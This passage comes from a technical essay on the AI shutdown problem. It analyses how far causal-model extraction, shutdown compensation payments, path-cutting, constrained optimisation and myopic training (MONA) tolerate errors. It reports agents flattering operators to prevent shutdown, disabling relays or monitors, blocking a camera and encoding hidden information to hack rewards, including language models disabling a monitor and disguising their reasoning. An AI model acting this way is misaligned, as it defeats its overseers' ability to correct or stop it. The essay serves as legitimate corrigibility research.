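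Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem also covers agents with some regret, which is the expected utility they lose compared with the best policy. For small regrets, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. If the predictor's regret can be as high as 0.05, it could switch anywhere between mx = 0.475 and mx = 0.525, and the designers would calculate an x between about 0.76 and 0.84. If the alarm raises the probability of a press only from 0.78 to 0.8, an error of that size could hide the arrow from alarm to press. Richens and Everitt therefore say that the reconstructed graph may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

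The theorem has three other conditions. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the environment must not be one of a few finely tuned cases in which a variable has no effect on average utility. The third condition matters most for shutdown, and it requires that the agent's decision not affect its utility through the environment. The predictor meets it because its prediction doesn't change whether anyone presses the button. The 2024 theorem doesn't cover agents that can flatter their operator or disable a relay, though these are the agents that most need an off-button.

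Richens and Everitt expected that this condition could be dropped, because it mainly simplified their proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools. It also provides an algorithm for extracting the causal knowledge, which can use causal facts the designers already know.

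### What an agent with many goals must know

An agent could also be general in the sense of achieving many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that such an agent must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work with theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

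In the 2025 theorem, goals consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, and the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Designers offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The one it pursues shows which it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

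For an agent that handles 50 subgoals with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when P is 0.5 and about 0.02, or twice P, when P is 0.01. Richens and colleagues note that agents need not learn about rare transitions. A shutdown request may well be a rare transition, so an agent could be very capable without having learned how often its operator requests shutdown.

In a test of a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle. This is encouraging, though a model of an operator and an office would need far more than 20 states.

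The extracted model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two variables change in the same time step, it can't generally show which causes the other. Designers might learn that an operator's bad mood and a shutdown request tend to occur together, but not whether cheering the operator up would prevent the request. The proof assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, but an agent can't observe an operator's intentions. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needn't have a predictive model.

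Richens and colleagues suggest that designers could use extracted models for safety methods that need accurate predictions, such as Farquhar and colleagues' objective. If the agent actually succeeds, as the theorem assumes, the algorithm recovers a model of how the environment really works. But if designers assume only that the agent acts sensibly given its own beliefs, the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, which could make the predictions inaccurate.

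### What ordinary behaviour reveals

These theorems suppose that designers can question an agent about a vast range of situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can infer from more limited records. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects its patients. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit everything seen in training, but they recommend opposite treatments for the new patients:

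| Situation | Expected utility, treatment 0 | Expected utility, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, other model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict its choice. Forcing a button up is the same sort of change as holding blood pressure fixed. Observers may therefore be unable to tell from an agent's behavior with a working button what it would do with a jammed one.

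The record does narrow treatment 1's advantage with blood pressure fixed, to between −0.4 and 0.8 across all the models that fit it. Bellot and colleagues then test how sensitive this range is to their assumptions. If the AI's probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total of 0.1, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed and the observer doesn't know what, the range is −1 to 1, which rules out nothing. Records from several environments and partial knowledge of the causal graph each narrow the range.

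Even a complete record of an AI's behavior can't reveal some of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decision would be worth the same to a person if that person belonged to a different group. If worth is measured from 0 to 1, the range of differences consistent with the AI's behavior is always one unit wide and includes zero. Watching the AI can therefore never establish that it means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair. It would probably be similarly hard to establish that an agent sees no benefit in changing its operator's mind, because that is also a belief about what would happen if one thing were different.

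### From the agent's model to the designer's

Carey had several reservations about whether the 2024 theorem makes incentive-based designs practical. One is that real AI systems aren't fully general, so they don't always have the causal model that a designer needs. AI systems have become much more general since Carey wrote this in 2024, but the theorem requires good decisions under every possible change to every relevant variable, which is far more than doing well at many tasks. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, though not the whole graph.

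Carey also points out that an agent may have the causal knowledge its designers need, but in a form they can't extract because it is spread over thousands or millions of weights. Researchers have had some success in simple settings. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they edited it, the predicted moves changed to match. Carey recommends more tests of this kind on leading systems. However, an Othello board has 64 squares with known contents, and nobody has such a clear list of what might affect an operator's decision.

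Carey still cautions that the theorem covers only what would happen under interventions. Instrumental control incentives, like path-specific effects, compare what happens under one action with what would have happened under another. Situations that combine the two can't occur, so an agent has little reason to learn about them. In the batch example, an agent could know the result of every possible intervention and still not know whether q is 0 or 1. Even if its designers extracted its knowledge perfectly, they would be left with the same range of scores, from 0 to 10. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of these incentives from realistic data will require either independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

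Even if designers successfully extract the agent's model, they have only a copy, and cutting an arrow in the copy does not change the agent. As before, if they train the agent only on scores calculated from the copy, it gains nothing from a path that the copy lacks. But if they give the agent the definition of the objective and let it calculate the scores, its behavior depends on its own model. Designers using Model 1 would then expect the agent to work slowly, but an agent using Model 2 would work fast, and no experiment could show which of them was mistaken.

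In that case, the agent has no reason to influence the request. It would have a reason if the designers' copy of the graph were missing a real arrow. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets 100 for continuing and 0 for shutting down, loses 1 by writing cheerful progress reports, but the reports lower the probability of a request by 0.02. The lower probability gains it 2 on average, so an agent that knows about the effect will write the reports. Designers who can recover probabilities only to within 0.04 might not find the arrow from reports to requests, and if they cut individual arrows, they would leave this one in place.

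The agent may know about such weak effects even when its regret suggests otherwise. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate model can still perform badly, for example because it makes mistakes in planning. Their method could then underestimate what the agent knows. If the agent later became better at planning, it could start to exploit an arrow that it already knew about but that its designers had never found.

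## How large an error can these designs tolerate, and what raises the tolerance?

A wrong causal model can leave an agent with something to gain from interfering with its off-button, but the agent interferes only if it would gain more than it loses. Most designs therefore have some margin for error. When the agent receives a fixed amount of utility on shutdown, we can calculate this margin from the first two theorems of Soares and colleagues.

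### The margin for a wrong payment

Let p be the probability that nobody presses the button if the agent leaves people alone. By manipulating them, the agent can lower the probability of a press by δ, but this reduces the value of its task by χ. Let v be the value of running after the manipulation, and c the payment on shutdown. The agent expects

p(v + χ) + (1 − p)c if it leaves people alone, and

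(p + δ)v + (1 − p − δ)c if it manipulates them.

The second amount is larger when

δ(v − c) > pχ.

The left side is the gain from running instead of shutting down in an extra share δ of cases, and the right side is the loss from the manipulation in the cases where the agent would have kept running anyway. Theorem 1 covers this situation, in which the payment is too low.

Suppose the task is worth 100 without manipulation, p is 0.5 and δ is 0.4. If manipulation lowers that value by 1, then v is 99, and the agent manipulates when 0.4 · (99 − c) > 0.5, which happens when the compensation c is below 97.75. The designers can therefore set c up to 2.25 below 100 without causing manipulation. If manipulation lowers the value by 0.01, they can set c only 0.0225 below 100.

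Theorem 2 covers the opposite mistake. If the agent can raise the probability of a press by δ at the same cost, it does so when δ(c − v) > pχ. With a cost of 1, this happens once the payment exceeds 100.25.

| Cost of manipulation | Lowest safe payment | Highest safe payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.5 | 102.5 |
| 1 | 97.75 | 100.25 |
| 0.01 | 99.9775 | 100.0025 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

In general, the designers can underpay by up to χ(1 + p/δ) and overpay by up to χ(p/δ − 1). Both margins are proportional to χ, so if a manipulation costs a hundredth as much, the estimate must be a hundred times as accurate. A more capable agent will probably find cheaper manipulations, so a payment that was accurate enough for one agent may not be accurate enough for its successor.

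The margin for overcompensating the agent for shutdown is narrower because the agent bears the loss from provoking a button press only if it keeps running, and it usually shuts down instead. If it can make a press certain, it never bears that loss, so any overcompensation is enough to make it provoke one. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, in which an agent whose rewards are all negative except for a zero at shutdown shuts itself down as soon as it can.

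The margin also depends on how likely a press is. If the agent can prevent a press entirely, the payment can fall short by χ/(1 − p). When people press the button one time in a hundred, the margin is 100χ, so an agent with a blocking cost of 1 wouldn't block the button even with no payment. But when the agent learns that a press is almost certain, the margin falls to about χ, so the design tolerates the least error when people want to use the button.

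These figures assume a single error, but under the 2015 scheme the utility that compensates the agent for a button press depends on its first action, so each action can have its own error. Suppose the agent has 1,000 possible actions, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The most overcompensated action then gets about 3.2 too much on average. With a press probability of 0.5, that action looks 1.6 better than it should, and the agent would give up 1 unit of utility to take it. Holtman warned in 2019 that an agent with an imperfect world model gains by exploiting noise in the model's weak parts. Holtman's remedy is to make the agent discount outcomes it can't predict well.

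### A missed path and a doubtful graph

The same reasoning applies to designs that cut paths. The earlier agent gets 100 for running and 0 for shutting down, and loses 1 if it flatters its operator. If the designers miss a route through which flattery lowers the probability of a shutdown request by d, the agent gains 100d − 1 by flattering. The design can tolerate this omission only if d is below 0.01.

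An effect of that size is hard to detect. At the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 37,500 cases with flattery and as many without to detect a fall in requests from 40 to 39 per cent. If the agent lost 0.01 by flattering, the designers would have to detect effects a hundred times smaller, which would take about 10,000 times as many cases.

The agent's incentive is the influence that the designers missed multiplied by what the agent loses in a shutdown. A roughly chosen reward for shutting down reduces that loss. If the agent also received a reward of 90, it would lose only 10, and the designers could miss a route that changed the probability by up to 0.1. Two crude protections may therefore work better than one fairly exact one, although a reward of 90 would be too large if the task's value fell below 90.

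An agent may also be unsure which graph is right. Suppose the designers fix the request at a default that they predict from the operator's mood. The agent assigns probability w to a graph in which flattery improves the mood and so changes the default, and 1 − w to a graph in which it doesn't. As calculated earlier, flattery is worth 79 in the first graph and 59 in the second, while doing nothing is worth 60 in both. The average value of flattery is

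79w + 59(1 − w) = 59 + 20w,

so the agent flatters if w is above 0.05. The benefit of flattery before its cost, 20w, shrinks in proportion to the weight on the faulty graph but reaches zero only when that weight does. If flattery cost 0.01, a weight of 0.0005 would be enough to tip the balance.

Even below the threshold, uncertainty may not keep the agent safe for long, because the agent gains by finding out which graph is right. At w = 0.04 it doesn't flatter. If it could learn the answer first, it would flatter only when doing so scored higher, and would average 60.76 instead of 60. It would give up as much as 0.76 to run an experiment that told it the answer.

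Designers who are unsure which causal graph is correct could cut every path that appears in any graph they find plausible. This reduces performance further, and it protects only if the correct graph is among those they considered. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that learn what people want. An agent that allows for only some kinds of modelling error is incorrigible when other kinds occur, so to stay corrigible in practice it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter.

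### Why the graph doesn't show the margin

Designers can't determine any of these margins from a causal graph, because the path criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It gives the same answer even when they have set the compensating reward exactly right.

Carey describes the criteria for single decisions as complete, meaning that they already rule out an incentive whenever the graph's structure alone can do so. Further analysis of the graph therefore wouldn't rule out any more incentives, and the designers would need quantitative information to do so.

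An incentive's strength can be measured by the most that the agent would give up to act on it. In the payment example, this is sδ/(p + δ) for an underpayment of s, so an agent underpaid by 10 would give up as much as 4.4 to prevent a press. Thornley's third theorem states that agents patient enough to be useful will give something up early on to influence a later press, and that more patient agents will give up more.

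Suppose two agents have the same causal graph, and each would gain 4 units of reward by preventing a press ten steps from now. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every step of delay would give up at most 0.004 units now to prevent the press, while one that takes off 1 per cent per step would give up as much as 3.6.

### What each remedy must still get right

Designers can widen the margin in several ways, but each of them depends on some other piece of knowledge.

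| Remedy | Errors it absorbs | What must still be right |
|---|---|---|
| A wider cut | Unknown influences on the fixed variable | Routes around that variable |
| Costlier manipulation | Moderate errors in payments and paths | The cost of the cheapest manipulation |
| Separate, weighted scores | Small errors in every score | The worst error in any situation |
| Constrained optimisation | Errors in the task reward | The model used to check the constraints |
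| Incomplete preferences | Errors in the value of running | Which outcomes the agent leaves unranked |
| Short-sighted training | Unknown paths through later events | The overseer's approval |

A wider cut, such as fixing the request instead of removing one arrow, can reduce performance, as it did for the agent that no longer had a reason to give honest warnings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that technical solutions to shutdown generally carry a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that whether that loss is justified depends on how much agents resist shutdown.

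Designers can widen the margin by making manipulation more costly or less effective. If a second, well-protected button reduced δ from 0.4 to 0.04 in the payment example, they could underpay by 13.5 instead of 2.25. But the agent will choose whichever route benefits it most, so if 99 routes cost 10 each and an equally effective one costs 0.01, the margin depends on the 0.01 route. Unlike a penalty, a lock raises a route's cost even if nobody has described that route in the agent's objective.

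Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an explicit bound on how much error a design can absorb. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It has five separate scores, for waiting, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing its task. The designers add these up with weights α₁ to α₅, large enough at the top that no gain on the task can outweigh a safety violation. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation is at most

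(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (planning error + 4 · model error),

where the Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights.

Suppose the weights are 50, 30, 20, 10 and 1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the smallest side-effect penalty is 0.5. The margins are then 48, 28 and 3. If planning is perfect and the total score is never off by more than 0.01, the probability of a violation is at most 1.6 per cent. But the total multiplies each score's error by its weight. If all five scores can be off by 0.01, the total can be off by 1.11, and the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Scaling up all the weights doesn't help, because the errors grow along with the margins. The bound also depends on the largest model error in any possible history, whereas testing usually measures the average error.

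As printed, the theorem for many rounds covers only agents that care very little about the future. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is how much the agent values a reward one step away compared with one now. The smallest margin is at most α₄ and the weights must add up to more than 4.5 times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1. Even for these agents, the bound grows more than tenfold with each additional round.

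Constrained optimisation removes the trade-off between reward and safety. Carey and Everitt let the agent maximise its task reward only among policies that are obedient and cautious and that guarantee the operator's vigilance. A policy that violates these constraints is excluded however much reward it would earn, so the designers don't have to balance one utility against another.

However, checking vigilance and caution requires an accurate model and the operator's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had this function could instead build an agent to maximise it. The certainty requirement is also strict, and some settings may have no policy that meets it. Carey and Everitt justify the requirement by proving that, for any policy that allows a lapse in vigilance, the operator's values could change in a way that makes the lapse arbitrarily harmful.

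A small error rate in checking the constraints can also have a large effect. Suppose 1,000 policies would manipulate the operator and the check wrongly passes 1 per cent of them. Ten manipulative policies then remain available, and if manipulation raises the reward, the agent will choose one of them. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes for vigilance and caution that don't need the full utility function, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or using methods that favour small or reversible effects. They leave open whether these substitutes come close enough.

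Designs that use incomplete preferences don't need exact compensation. If an agent is indifferent between running and shutting down, any small improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer it. Thornley points out that a small improvement may not have this effect if the agent has a gap in its preferences between the two.

We can picture such an agent as valuing shutdown at 0 on one scale and 200 on another, and preferring an option only if it is better on both. With the numbers from the payment example and a cost of 1, preventing a press is worth 89.1 on the first scale and 109.1 on the second, while leaving people alone is worth 50 and 150. Each option is better on one scale, so the agent has no preference between them. The value of the task would have to rise from 100 to above 202.25 before the agent preferred to prevent a press.

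But this insensitivity also weakens the deterrent. Even if prevention lost the agent 20, it would still be better on the first scale and worse on the second, so these preferences would not stop the agent from choosing it. The designers therefore need another rule, such as Thornley's later proposal to compare only histories of the same length. Under that rule, prevention loses 20 whenever the agent keeps running and gains nothing when it shuts down. The designers must also train an agent that has preference gaps between running and shutting down but clear preferences about its work. In 2024, Thornley found no condition of the three theorems that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate while also relying on the violation to keep the agent shutdownable.

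### Training that ignores later rewards

Designers can also block paths without listing them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, including those it brings about by tampering with something. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that credit. Their method's full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

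immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to.

The agent provably has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. If it disables a relay that carries shutdown requests, and a later request fails as a result, training gives it no credit for the work it goes on to complete. This holds even if the designers don't know about the relay, as long as they choose steps short enough that the agent can't both tamper and benefit within one step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer.

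Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary training, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent didn't learn to do this, and scored about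 as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid where an agent earns reward by pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. In the released results for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5 per cent of cases. MONA led to it in none, and the MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

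The protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and hacking returned. The overseer therefore has to judge plans by whether they look good, and any route by which real results affect that judgement is an arrow missing from the designers' graph.

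Designers can also let the agent count rewards for several steps ahead. In the camera task, lengthening this horizon improved performance at first, but lengthening it further brought the hacking back. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, which narrowed the range of horizons that worked without hacking.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found AlphaGo's Move 37, a Go move that experts first took for a mistake. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. They also note that it removes only the incentive that comes from training, so an agent might still pursue a hack because of a disposition it acquired some other way.

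*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the camera task's perfect overseer with learned ones. The agent trained with the best of these didn't hack, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because the agents had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and may not have learned enough to hack. The learned overseer also included a model trained to predict the camera trick. Designers couldn't train such a model for a hack they didn't know about, and much of MONA's appeal was that they didn't need to know about a hack to prevent it.

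Hudson's corrigibility transformation is also short-sighted, but it uses the agent's own predictions instead of an overseer's. In one grid test, the agent had to accept shutdown through an official channel while disabling an unofficial one. It usually did so after training with the transformation, but almost never with the alternatives, which included rewarding updates and forcing the agent to accept them.

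Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts, without training them on it. The models had programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4 per cent of the time with the ordinary goal and 1.0 per cent with the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3 to 0.1 per cent. They cheated about as often with either goal, but with the transformed one they let the monitor stop them.

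A trained agent's predictions would contain errors, and the transformation would tolerate some better than others. The agent uses the same prediction to value accepting and refusing an update, so an error in that prediction cancels out and the agent still accepts to get the small bonus. Errors that differ between actions don't cancel. If the agent overestimates the value of a detour to disable the shutdown channel by more than the value it would lose by taking the detour, it takes it.
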